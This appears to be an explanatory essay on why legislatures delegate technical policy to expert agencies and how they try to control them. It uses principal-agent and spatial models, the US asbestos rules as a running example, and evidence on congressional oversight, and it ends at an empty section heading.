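# Delegation to expert agencies and the limits of political control over technical policy

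## Why legislatures hand technical decisions to agencies

Legislatures in every modern democracy leave much of the detail of their statutes to agencies, which are specialised public bodies staffed by unelected officials. Political scientists and lawyers call this delegation. It covers drug approval, air pollution, car safety and many other areas. The long-running debate about delegation is over whether politicians can get the decisions they would want from an agency that knows more than they do.

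A standard example is whether to ban asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire and causes several cancers. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, uses it to show what a legislature gains and risks by delegating. The US Congress could vote on a ban itself. The usual argument for leaving the decision to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is that the EPA can better estimate how much illness a ban would prevent and what it would cost industry. The risk is that EPA officials may be more zealous than the typical member of Congress and might ban asbestos in circumstances where Congress, with the same information, would not. Congress would also struggle to detect this, because it would need the expertise it relied on the EPA to provide.

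That knowledge is detailed and mostly dull. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States. In the rule, *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), officials counted eight plants that still used asbestos diaphragms to make chlorine and caustic soda, and estimated that converting them would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. They expected the plants to convert over the coming decades anyway, so their estimate of the ban's net effect was far smaller, ranging from a cost of $7 million a year to a saving of $1 million a year at a 3 per cent discount rate. The result depends on whether a purer grade of caustic soda continues to sell for a higher price, a question on which few legislators have a view.

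### Principals, agents and what can go wrong between them

Scholars usually describe the relationship with a model from economics, in which a principal (here Congress) hands a decision to an agent (here the EPA) that decides on its behalf. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, follows the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan in resting the modern literature on two premises, that agents often want something different from what their principals want and that agents know more. If either premise fails, most of the problem goes away. For example, an EPA with exactly the same aims as Congress could withhold information without doing harm.

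The agent's advantage in knowledge takes two forms. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as what the exposure studies imply for a mechanic who changes asbestos brakes. Hidden action is what the agent does unobserved. Congress can read the finished rule, but it cannot easily tell whether EPA staff spent two years or two weeks on the exposure data. Hidden information about an agent's real aims or ability may lead the principal to pick the wrong agent, which economists call adverse selection. When the agent's actions are hidden, it may cut corners, a problem known as moral hazard.

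Bureaucratic drift is the distance between what an agency does and what its principal would want with the same information. If Congress dislikes a ban only because it has not read the studies, the ban is not drift. This makes drift hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a fully informed Congress would have chosen. In the 2024 rule, the EPA valued the cancers it could count at about $6,000 a year, far less than the cost of conversion, and it lacked the data to count the benefits for several products and diseases. The low figure does not establish drift, because the Toxic Substances Control Act, the statute behind the rule, requires the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and then to remove the risk. On this evidence, the EPA may have done what Congress told it to do.

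Slack is effort that an agency could make but does not. In Stephenson's account, it consists of leisure or perks, which officials value but their overseers do not. An EPA office would be slacking if it reused an old exposure survey when it had the staff and money for a new one.

The EPA's first attempt to ban asbestos, in 1989, may be a real case of slack. The agency had worked on the rule for ten years, and its expert panel had reviewed more than a hundred studies. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit nevertheless sent the rule back for lack of substantial evidence. Rothschild (2024) argues that the EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds if it had used information already available to it to quantify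 the benefits and put dollar values on them. If so, the agency left useful work undone. But officials who spent a decade on a rule were hardly idle, and they may have just misjudged what the judges would require, which is hard to distinguish from slack from the outside.

### How a US agency makes a rule

An American agency can regulate only where a statute authorizes it to. Before the agency publishes a proposed rule, the draft often goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget agency in the White House. OIRA reviews "significant" rules, including those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The agency then publishes its proposal and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 90 days. It must review the comments and may change the proposal in response. OIRA reviews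 the rule again before the final version is published, according to Dudley's *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and in most cases waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and there is a strong legal presumption that courts may hear their cases. An agency must follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021).

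The chrysotile ban went through all these stages. Congress passed the statute in 1976. The EPA finished its risk evaluation in December 2020 and published its proposal on 12 April 2022. It received 10,847 public comments, only 158 of them unique, according to *Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The EPA reopened the comment period in March 2023 to take in new information, sent the rule to the White House budget agency for review, and published the final version on 28 March 2024.

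Chemical industry associations challenged the ban in court for going too far, while a steelworkers' union and a group of public health bodies and firefighters challenged it for not going far enough. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts that the EPA began reconsidering the rule in 2025, after a change of president, but gave up in July. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). It found that no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning an injury of its own that entitled it to sue, so it did not rule on whether the ban was sound. The EPA had issued the 2024 rule forty-five years after its first notice on asbestos, in 1979.

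The chain of delegation differs in other democracies. In the United States an agency has at least two principals, a president and a Congress whom voters elect separately. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government holds office because it commands a majority in parliament, so authority runs closer to a single line, from voters to parliament to ministers to officials. Parliament passes an act that empowers ministers to make regulations, and it can usually reject those regulations but not amend them. British ministers used such a power to ban chrysotile in 1999. The line is longer in the European Union, where the member states' governments and the European Parliament pass the law and can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to settle technical details. Expert bodies such as the European Chemicals Agency mostly advise, and the Commission decides. The Commission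 also acted against chrysotile in 1999, by updating the technical annex of an older law. The theory and evidence on delegation come mostly from the United States, so their implications about presidents, OIRA or American courts may not apply elsewhere.

### The Progressive case for neutral experts

The American case for expert agencies dates from the Progressive movement of the early twentieth century. Its thinkers had watched party bosses hand out public jobs and favours, and they wanted to separate administration from politics. *A Public Choice Progressivism, Continued* (Spence, 2002) traces the idea through Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist before he became president, who hoped permanent civil servants would clean up official life "by establishing the sanctity of public office as a public trust". Protected from politicians, such officials could build expertise and apply it to public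 problems, much as the new scientific managers were doing in business.

James Landis, a law professor who had also served as a regulator, gave the argument its best-known legal form in 1938. He stressed the "advantages of specialization". A legislature that delegates does not have to keep adjusting its statutes, and people who work on the subject full time make better adjustments. Spence has some sympathy for the Progressives' conclusion but finds their faith in science a bit naive and their view of politicians too dark.

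The argument is weakest where it assumes that experts are neutral. A toxicologist can estimate how many cancers a ban would prevent, but not how much money society should spend to prevent one. Stephenson makes the same distinction in formal terms. Nearly everyone, left or right, prefers a rule that saves more lives per dollar, but people disagree about how many lives per dollar are enough, and an agency has to choose a threshold. Officials also have interests of their own. Gersen lists those that scholars have proposed, including bigger budgets, more power, an easier life and the policies that officials personally believe in, and reports a general consensus that nobody knows what the typical official wants. The popular view that agencies always try to expand their authority has only mixed support. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, for example, the EPA insisted that it had no authority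 to regulate greenhouse gases.

### Other reasons to delegate

The textbook explanation of delegation is that agencies have more expertise than legislatures. There are several rival explanations, and each implies something different about how much control politicians want.

The simplest alternative to the expertise explanation is that legislatures lack time. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015), in *Democratic Rulemaking*, count more than 2,800 final rules from US agencies in 2013, against 72 public laws from Congress. Many of those rules were trivial, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in important decisions. Still, Congress could not have written them all, even if its members had the technical expertise.

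A less flattering explanation is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. A legislator can take credit for a law that promises safe workplaces and leave an agency to face the anger when a factory has to pay for it. Voters often cannot tell whether legislators delegated for a good reason, such as the agency's knowledge, or for a bad one. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, points out that people knew of the dangers of asbestos from at least the mid-1930s, yet the US government acted chiefly as a promoter of the industry well into the 1970s. In Twight's account, members of Congress claimed credit for helping the industry while the harm stayed obscure, and switched to avoiding blame once they could no longer keep it from the public. This history is modest support for the theory, because it would also fit a simpler explanation in which Congress responded to voters who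 had only just learned of the danger.

Delegation can also constrain future governments. The classic case is the central bank. Politicians who promise low inflation will be tempted to break the promise later, so they give the decision to a bank that does not answer to them day by day. A majority that expects to lose the next election has a similar motive to make its policies hard for its successors to reverse. Agency procedure helps because a successor who wants to undo a rule must propose the change, take comments and then face the courts. The EPA's abandoned attempt to reopen the asbestos ban in 2025 fits this theory, though it does not prove that the procedure stopped the agency.

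If legislators delegate to escape blame or to bind their successors, weak political control is part of what they wanted. Evidence that Congress does little to supervise an agency therefore does not by itself show whether Congress was unable to do more or preferred not to.

### The puzzle of the missing expertise

Stiglitz (2018), in *Delegating for Trust*, challenges the expertise account by asking why Congress does not acquire more knowledge itself if it delegates because it lacks knowledge. Congress could hire far more scientists and economists of its own. Legislatures do run technical offices, but these are much smaller than agencies. Alternatively, Congress could keep the agencies as advisers and vote on the rules itself. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely raised this puzzle decades earlier.

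Some of the largest delegations are especially hard to explain by a lack of expertise in Congress. In 1933 Congress wrote the rule that separated commercial from investment banking, but in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it left the rule to agencies. Stiglitz sees no great technical obstacle that would have kept Congress from writing the rule itself again, and says much the same of fuel economy standards for cars. These decisions were important but not urgent, so Congress had both reason and time to acquire any expertise it lacked.

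Stiglitz argues that Congress delegates more because voters distrust it than because it lacks knowledge. Voters suspect, often with reason, that money from special interests shapes what legislators do. Legislators cannot easily remove this suspicion by promising to resist that influence, because nobody can hold them to the promise. An agency, by contrast, must give notice, hear objections, publish its reasons and defend them before a judge who can throw the rule out. Those constraints make its reasoning more believable than a floor vote, and a legislator who hands over a decision benefits from that credibility at the next election. On this view, more staff for Congress would not help much, since voters would still suspect a better-informed legislature.

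The asbestos statute fits this account in one respect. Congress told judges to set aside an EPA rule unless substantial evidence supported it, a stricter test than most agency rules face, and it gave interested parties a chance to cross-examine witnesses. Congress had no obvious need for either provision if it only wanted the EPA's knowledge. But companies that feared a ban would also have wanted these hurdles, so the statute doesn't show which explanation is right. Stiglitz later reported experiments supporting the theory in *The Reasoning State* (2022).

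Stiglitz keeps expertise as part of the explanation, and it would be a mistake to reject it. Congress could hardly write standards detailed enough to replace the roughly 1,500 judges who decide Social Security claims, and some knowledge comes only from running a programme day to day. Trust is most useful for explaining why Congress delegates large, slow decisions that it could have studied itself. Expertise, the older explanation, is still the main reason it delegates questions like the risk from a worn asbestos gasket, where the facts are obscure and someone has to collect them.

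## The basic model: expert knowledge against differing aims

Political scientists usually study the choice to delegate with the spatial model, which places policies on a line. For asbestos, the line might run from lax to strict regulation. Each actor has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and is worse off the farther the actual outcome is from that point. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, uses the model to weigh an agency's ability to fit policy to circumstances against the risk of bureaucratic drift.

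### Deciding alone or handing over the decision

Put the principal's ideal point at 0 and the agent's at d, so that d measures how far apart their aims are. Whoever decides picks a policy, p, but the outcome also depends on a shock, e, which stands for everything relevant that the principal cannot see:

outcome = p + e

If Congress sets a limit on asbestos in workplace air, for example, the illness that follows depends on how dangerous low doses are. The shock is zero on average, and its variance (the average of its square) is σ². The principal knows how large shocks tend to be, while the agent sees the actual shock before choosing. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal point, so a distance of 2 gives a loss of 4 and a distance of 3 gives a loss of 9.

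If the principal decides alone, its expected loss from a policy p is p² + σ², because the shock averages zero and so adds only its variance, σ². The principal minimizes this loss by setting p = 0, which leaves a loss of σ².

If the principal delegates, the agent sees e and sets p = d − e. The shock cancels out, so the outcome is always d and the principal loses d². The principal therefore delegates when d² is less than σ², or equivalently, when d is smaller than the shock's standard deviation, σ.

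Suppose d = 2 and σ = 3, and the shock is either +3 or −3 with equal probability. A principal that decides alone sets the policy at 0 and ends up with regulation that is 3 too strict or 3 too lax, for a loss of 9 either way. If it delegates, regulation is always 2 too strict, for a loss of 4. The agent gains even more from delegation, which reduces its average loss from 13 to 0.

Bureaucratic drift therefore does not prove that delegation has failed. The agent in this example always regulates more strictly than the principal wants, yet the principal is still right to delegate the decision. A critic who argues that Congress should take a decision back has to show that the drift does more harm than Congress's own ignorance would.

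Comparing d² with σ² gives two predictions. The first, the ally principle, is that a principal should choose the closest of several equally informed agents and be readier to delegate when the available agent is close. This is because the loss from delegating rises with d, while the loss from deciding alone does not depend on d. The second prediction is that uncertainty favours delegation, because the gain from delegating is σ² − d². If σ falls from 3 to 1 in the example, the loss from deciding alone falls to 1 while the loss from delegating stays at 4, so the principal keeps the decision. This would help to explain why Congress writes income tax rates into statutes and leaves exposure limits to agencies, though legislators have other reasons to keep control of taxes.

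### Advice, full delegation and a cap

A principal could also ask the agent for advice and then decide for itself, or delegate within limits. Economists compare these arrangements using a standard example, which Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace to the economist Bengt Holmström. The agent sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and every value is equally likely. The principal wants the decision to equal the state. The agent wants the decision to exceed the state by a fixed amount, called its bias, which is 0.2 here. In the asbestos case, the state might be how dangerous the fibre is, and the decision might be how strict to make the rule.

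Losses are squared distances again. The principal's expected losses are as follows:

| Arrangement | Decision | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 0.5 every time | 0.083 |
| Agent advises, principal decides | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| Agent decides freely | State plus 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Agent decides, up to a cap of 0.8 | State plus 0.2, but never above 0.8 | 0.029 |

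If the principal decides alone, its expected loss equals the variance of the state. Without the expert's information, the principal picks the midpoint, and the average squared distance from the midpoint is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Advice is of limited help. If the principal believed whatever number the agent reported, the agent would add 0.2 to the truth. The principal would anticipate this and subtract 0.2, the agent would add more, and exact reports would soon carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that the agent can still convey some information, but only coarsely, in effect by reporting which interval the state lies in.

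With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two intervals, and they must meet at 0.1. When the agent reports "low", the principal picks the middle of the lower interval, 0.05. When it reports "high", the principal picks 0.55. An agent that sees a state of exactly 0.1 would like a decision of 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Below 0.1 it prefers the low decision and above 0.1 the high one, so it has no reason to lie. The intervals are unequal because the agent always wants a higher decision than the principal does, so the principal can trust a report of "high" only if it covers a wide range of states. Nine times out of ten, the principal learns only that the state is above 0.1.

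The principal's loss is the variance that remains after the report. An interval of width w has a variance of w²/12, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1²/12 + 0.9 × 0.9²/12, or 0.061. This is the best case for a single round of advice. There is always another equilibrium in which the principal ignores the agent, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

The agent also suffers from its lack of credibility. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, note that under any form of non-binding advice, the agent's expected loss exceeds the principal's by the square of the bias. In this example, the agent's expected loss is 0.101. It would be only 0.040 if the agent could commit to telling the truth.

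Longer conversations do little to change this. Goltsman and colleagues showed that the lowest expected loss the principal can achieve with non-binding advice is b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias, even if a neutral mediator passes messages on and deliberately blurs some of them. Here that is 0.053.

An agent that decides freely overshoots by 0.2 every time, which gives the principal a loss of 0.2², or 0.040. So even ideal advice is worse for the principal than letting the agent decide. Dessein (2002) found that this holds quite generally, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, a single round of advice becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25, while full delegation is still better than deciding alone up to a bias of about 0.29. That limit is the standard deviation of the state, as in the simpler model.

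The principal can do better still with a cap. Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* is the starting point for this result. Suppose the agent may choose anything up to 0.8. For states below 0.6, the cap does not bind, and the agent overshoots by 0.2 as before. These states come up 60 per cent of the time and contribute 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024, to the expected loss. For states between 0.6 and 1, the agent would like to go beyond 0.8 but has to stop there. A decision of 0.8 is then never off by more than 0.2 and is usually off by much less, so these states add only 0.005, for a total of 0.029.

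The best cap is 0.8 because that is the average of the states in which the cap binds. A higher cap would make decisions too strict on average in those states, and a lower one would make them too lax. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other binding rule, including one that uses chance to keep the agent honest, gives the principal a lower expected loss in this setting.

The ally principle also applies to how much discretion the principal should give. The best cap is 0.9 for an agent with a bias of 0.1 and 0.6 for one with a bias of 0.4. At a bias of 0.5 or more, the principal fixes the decision at 0.5. A cap alone is enough only because the principal knows which way the agent leans. Laussel and Long (2019) found that voters who do not know a future politician's preferences should impose a floor as well as a cap. They also found that the range between the two should widen as the state becomes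 more uncertain, as the simpler model predicts.

### Why a cap needs commitment

If the agent picks 0.5 under a cap of 0.8, the principal can infer that the state is 0.3 and would then prefer to overrule the agent and choose 0.3. But an agent that expects to be overruled will not pick 0.5 when the state is 0.3. It will exaggerate, and the principal will adjust for the exaggeration. The outcome is then the same as with nonbinding advice, and the principal's loss is 0.061. The principal therefore gets the agent's information only if the agent trusts it to accept a policy 0.2 higher than the principal would like.

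Antić and Iaryczower (2020) argue in *Beyond Delegation* that a principal that cannot commit will always use what it has learned to choose the policy it likes best, so it cannot reward the agent for revealing information. Full delegation also depends on the principal's commitment not to overrule the agent. A cap of 0.8 is easier to sustain, because when the agent picks 0.8, the principal knows only that the state lies between 0.6 and 1, and would have chosen 0.8 itself.

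Dessein found that a principal that keeps a veto usually does worse than one that gives it up, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This finding bears on how easily politicians should be able to overturn an agency's decisions. In the United States, Congress generally needs a new statute to override an agency, and statutes are hard to pass. This gives Congress some ability to commit to not interfering, even without a promise. A British government with a secure majority can change the law more easily, so its promises not to interfere should be less credible unless it has a reputation to protect.

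### When a less expert agent is better

Anesi and Seidmann showed that whenever the bias is in a middle range, the principal is better off if the agent knows less than it could. A small change to the example above shows why.

Suppose the agent, still with a bias of 0.2, can tell only whether the state is above or below 0.5. The principal offers it two choices, 0.25 and 0.75. When the state is in the lower half, the agent's best guess is 0.25, so it would like a decision of 0.45. It chooses 0.25 because that is closer to 0.45 than 0.75 is. When the state is in the upper half, it chooses 0.75. The principal's expected loss is the variance within each half, 0.021, which is lower than the 0.029 it could get from a fully informed agent with the same bias.

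This arrangement would not work with a full expert, which would choose 0.75 in any state above 0.3 because the higher option is then closer to what it wants. The less expert agent cannot identify the borderline cases, so it cannot exploit them. Its advantage disappears if the bias is very small, because a full expert then does almost exactly what the principal wants. It also disappears if the bias is so large that delegating to an expert is worthless. The result also depends on the agent being ignorant of the right things, which a legislature could hardly arrange. Still, it means that a legislature does not automatically benefit when it pays for an agency to have better data.

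Anesi and Seidmann mainly studied cases with a limited number of possible states. In these cases, the principal does best to offer a menu with gaps, which stops the agent from choosing a compromise. In their example of a murder trial, the judge tells jurors that they may convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the lesser crime took place. Jurors who suspect murder but are sure that there was no manslaughter therefore cannot convict of manslaughter as a compromise. As the number of possible states grows, the best menu approaches Holmström's cap.

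A cap also stops being the best arrangement when a policy's effect depends on how much money the legislature puts into it. Antić and Iaryczower use the example of a financial crisis in which the Treasury knows better than Congress whether to rescue large firms or small ones, but favours large ones. Congress then does best to approve a smaller bailout when the Treasury proposes to favour large firms, sometimes smaller than either Congress or the Treasury would want if both knew the facts. This discourages the Treasury from exaggerating the case for large firms. The argument applies less well to a rule like the asbestos ban, where private companies bear most of the cost and Congress has no large budget to cut.

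### What survives when the assumptions change

The basic model rests on convenient assumptions, and its predictions may depend on them. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) checked much of the literature for this problem. They found that surprisingly few results require the principal to be risk-averse. Many more require uncertainty to be the same whichever policy the principal picks, an assumption that hardly anyone had examined.

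The example with d = 2 and σ = 3 illustrates both findings. Squared losses make the principal averse to risk, because doubling a miss more than doubles the loss. If the loss is instead simply the distance between the outcome and what the principal wants, the principal loses 3 by deciding alone and 2 by delegating, so it still delegates. The agent's knowledge brings the outcome closer to what the principal wants, which benefits the principal whatever its attitude to risk.

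Suppose now that uncertainty varies with the policy. Any new rule carries a shock of +3 or −3, but everyone knows that the existing rule's outcome is 1.5. If the principal leaves the existing rule in place, it loses 1.5², or 2.25. It would lose 4 by delegating, so it keeps the decision and changes nothing. This can't happen in the original model, where every policy is equally risky, however familiar it is. In real legislation, the effects of a ban are usually much harder to predict than the effects of doing nothing.

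The prediction that uncertainty favours delegation also has exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann constructed a case with three possible states in which a wider spread, with the same average, makes delegation less valuable. In their model, the prediction fails only if the states are not equally likely.

Jo (2010) reports in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that Bendor and Meirowitz found that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed. It can fail when agents know only part of the shock or differ in ability. If an agency's aims are at distance d from the principal's, and the part of the shock it misses has variance s², the principal's expected loss from delegating is d² + s². An agency at a distance of 1 that leaves a variance of 5 therefore produces a loss of 6, while an agency at a distance of 2 that sees the whole shock produces a loss of only 4. The principal should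 pick the more distant agency in this case, and a president who fills an agency with loyal amateurs may be wrongly choosing closeness over expertise.

Ball and Gao (2024) give another reason to prefer some difference in aims. A slightly biased agent can be better than an unbiased one when information takes effort or money to acquire.

Which agent to choose and how much discretion to give an existing agent are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Jo illustrates the difference with earlier work by the political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty, who studied agencies with little capacity to carry out their own decisions. In their model, the legislature gives more discretion to a distant agent than to a close one. It would still choose the close agent if it could, even though this pattern of discretion looks like a clear breach of the ally principle. Wide discretion for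 a distant agency therefore does not show that anyone wanted the agency to be distant.

### An agency made up of several people

The models so far treat the agency as one person with a single ideal point. Jo divides it into a boss and a subordinate, who both see the shock. The subordinate, who stands for the permanent civil service, chooses the policy first. The boss, who stands for the political appointee at the top, can then change it, but doing so takes time and effort.

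Suppose the principal's ideal point is 0, the subordinate's is 3, and the boss loses 4 by changing the policy. With squared losses, the boss steps in only if the outcome would be more than 2 away from the boss's ideal point. The subordinate knows this and goes as far as the boss will tolerate. If the principal appoints a perfect ally as boss, at 0, the subordinate chooses an outcome of 2, the boss lets it stand, and the principal loses 4. If the principal instead appoints a boss at −2, who wants much laxer regulation than the principal does, the subordinate can go only as far as 0, which is exactly what the principal wants.

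The principal therefore does best with a boss whose aims lean away from the staff's. Jo shows that this holds in general, so a principal free to appoint anyone never picks a boss who shares its ideal point when the civil servants' aims differ from its own.

The same example shows that a principal does not always delegate more to an agency with a closer head. If σ² is 3, the principal would refuse to delegate to the agency under its ally, because it would lose 4 by delegating and 3 by deciding itself, but it would delegate to the agency under the boss at −2. A researcher who measured only the distance between the legislature and the agency's head would see more delegation to the more distant head.

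Sometimes the boss makes no difference. With the subordinate at 3 and a cost of 4, any boss between 1 and 5 gets an outcome of 3. Political appointees come and go with presidents while most civil servants stay, so an agency's policy may hardly change after an election even when its leadership is completely replaced. And because the boss lets small departures pass and stops large ones, the agency's choices can form a cycle that no single ideal point could produce. It may pick a strict rule over a moderate one and a moderate rule over a lax one, yet pick the lax rule over the strict one.

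This is a serious problem for the ally principle as a guide to appointments, because the principal can no longer predict the outcome from the views of the person in charge. It is less of a problem for the basic comparison between drift and ignorance. Once the principal knows what outcome an agency will produce, it still compares the loss from that outcome with the loss from deciding alone.

### The evidence from American statutes

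The best-known test of the ally principle is *Delegating Powers* (1999) by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran. They studied about 250 important US laws passed after the Second World War, using summaries by Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that covers Congress. They measured discretion as the share of a law's main provisions that gave authority to the executive branch, reduced to reflect the law's procedural constraints, such as reporting requirements and time limits.

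Epstein and O'Halloran had no direct measure of how far an agency's aims were from those of Congress, so they used party control. Under unified government, the same party holds the presidency and Congress, so the president's appointees should be closer to what the majority in Congress wants. If the ally principle is right, Congress should delegate more in those periods. Jo reports that Epstein and O'Halloran did find less delegation under divided government. They also found that individual legislators were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party.

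Both findings are in the direction the model predicts, and the one about individual votes is useful because it does not rest only on comparing one period with another. But legislators have many reasons besides reluctance to delegate for voting against a bill that a president of the other party supports. The measure of discretion is also rough, since a provision that lets an agency design a form counts as much as one that lets it ban a product. And the sample includes only laws that passed, so if divided government blocks the bills that would have delegated most, those laws will delegate less on average even if no legislator considered how close the agency's views were to their own.

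Jo's main criticism is that the test is indirect. It works only if unified government brings agencies closer to Congress, and nobody measured whether it did. An agency whose senior civil servants have served for twenty years may be no closer to Congress after an election than before it.

Studies of American state governments have produced less support. Huber, Charles Shipan and a colleague examined the level of detail in 1995 and 1996 state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They took longer and more specific laws as a sign that legislators wanted to limit the agency's discretion, and concluded that unified government goes with more delegation. Jo doubts this conclusion because the effect is the sum of two statistical estimates, and the researchers did not report how the two were correlated, so readers cannot tell whether the sum differs reliably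 from zero. Craig Volden studied a welfare programme for poor families with children from 1935 to 1996 and found no association between divided government and how much state legislatures delegated.

These studies give the ally principle some support in national legislation but little elsewhere. The mixed results could mean that the principle is wrong, that party control is a poor measure of an agency's aims, or that agencies with several layers behave as Jo describes. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, and better measures of what agency officials want would help more than another count of provisions.

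### Are the two premises true?

In 1998 the political scientists Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier raised a more basic objection, that scholars had built a large literature on the two assumptions of conflicting aims and unequal knowledge but had made little attempt to test them. They asked whether the assumptions fail in some cases, and what would happen to the theory if researchers let them vary.

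In the earlier example of the spatial model, d = 2 and σ = 3. If the two sides instead wanted the same thing, d would be 0, the principal would lose nothing by delegating, and controls on the agency would be wasteful. If the principal could see the shock itself, perhaps because lobbyists and its own staff had told it enough, it could decide alone without loss and would not need the agency's expertise.

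The most important case is one in which the agent knows as little as the principal. The agent then aims for its own ideal point and misses by the full shock, so the principal loses d² + σ², or 13, compared with 9 if it had decided alone. Delegation adds the loss from drift without bringing any expertise to reduce the loss from the shock. A legislature that sets up an agency for a new and poorly understood technology may be in this position for some time, until the agency learns something the legislature does not know.

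Waterman and Meier's objection weakens a common use of the model, though it doesn't affect the algebra. Researchers often assume that an agency and a legislature disagree, then treat every difference in their behaviour as a sign of drift. A researcher who did this with the 2024 asbestos rule would blame the EPA for setting cost aside, even though the statute required it to. Whether the EPA and Congress wanted different things, and how much more the EPA knew, are questions of fact.

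## How politicians try to control agencies

In the basic model, a principal that delegates has to accept whatever drift follows, but real politicians try to reduce it. They use ex post control after an agency has acted, through hearings, budget cuts, dismissals and new laws, and ex ante control before it acts, through the agency's structure, staffing, mandate and procedures. Both kinds of control have to work even though politicians know less than the agency does.

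### Hearings, budgets, dismissals and new laws

At a congressional hearing, a committee questions officials in public. The hearing itself changes no policy. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) argues that hearings influence agencies mainly through what Congress may do next. If an agency ignores the committee, the committee can ask the full Congress to narrow the agency's powers or rewrite its mandate. *Abdication or Delegation?* (McCubbins 1999) calls this threat "the big club behind the door", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Barry Weingast. Officials who expect punishment will change course to avoid it. This helps a Congress that knows little about an agency's work, because officials have to work out for themselves what Congress would punish.

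Feinstein gives an example from road safety. In 2000, after more than a hundred deaths involving failed Firestone tyres, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting accident claims by mid-2002. The agency fell behind, which legislators could see without knowing anything about tyres. A House subcommittee criticized the agency's head at a hearing in 2002, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later, though it might have done so anyway.

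The punishments Congress can threaten all have weaknesses. The political scientist Terry Moe described some of them in a 1987 article, which is summarized in graduate students' notes on Wikisum (*Moe*). If an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget leaves it with even less money for enforcement. The president holds most of the power to dismiss officials, and can remove the heads of ordinary executive agencies without asking Congress. The president also nominates their successors, and the Senate usually confirms them.

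Politicians can also override an agency by passing a new law, which needs the support of the House, the Senate and normally the president. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows why this can fail even when everyone can see what the agency has done. Suppose the House's ideal policy is 0, the Senate's is 4 and the president's is 10, and they have compromised on 5. If the agency delivers 9, the president will prefer it to 5 and veto any bill to restore the compromise. The agency can choose any policy between 0 and 10 without being overridden, because changing it would make either the House or the president worse off.

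If the agency goes as far as 13, all three want to correct it. But the president is only 3 away from 13 and will reject anything below 7, so the new law will end up somewhere between 7 and 10. The original deal is out of reach, though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody was deceived. (The example leaves out veto overrides and treats the episode as a single encounter. McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings would be more complicated.)

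They believe something like this happened with air pollution. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, courts required the EPA to keep already clean air from getting significantly worse. Congress had not anticipated this, but its members and the president disagreed too much to undo it. In 1977 they instead changed the EPA's procedures to require a fuller written record and clearer reasons for its rules.

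Congress used to have a tool that was easier to use, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without the president's signature. By 1982, 193 statutes contained one. The Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983, which made it harder for Congress to control agencies after they had made a decision.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Before politicians can punish an agency, they have to find out that it has done something they dislike. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguish two ways of doing so in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for errors themselves, for instance by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for affected groups to complain. The rulemaking procedure helps those groups by giving them early notice of what an agency plans.

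McCubbins gives several reasons why politicians should prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and often find problems that no voter cares about. A complaint comes from someone who cares, and a legislator who deals with it can claim the credit. The legislator also doesn't have to master the technical details, only to learn whether the agency is serving the legislator's interests. In the fight over the 2024 asbestos ban, a legislator allied with the chemical companies or the steelworkers' union could take a position without reading an exposure study.

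Complaints only partly make up for a legislator's lack of knowledge. Legislators can learn from them who is unhappy, but not which side is right about the risk, and both sides have reason to exaggerate. People also have to know that they have been harmed before they can complain. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so a mechanic who breathed the dust in 1965 might have had no symptoms to complain about in 1975.

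McCubbins acknowledges that scattered groups that don't take part in an agency's proceedings are less likely to become an electoral force, so legislators risk little by neglecting them. Fire alarms may therefore serve legislators well while leaving much of the public unprotected. They also work only if someone responds, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know far less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let people complain.

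### Tilting the agency in advance

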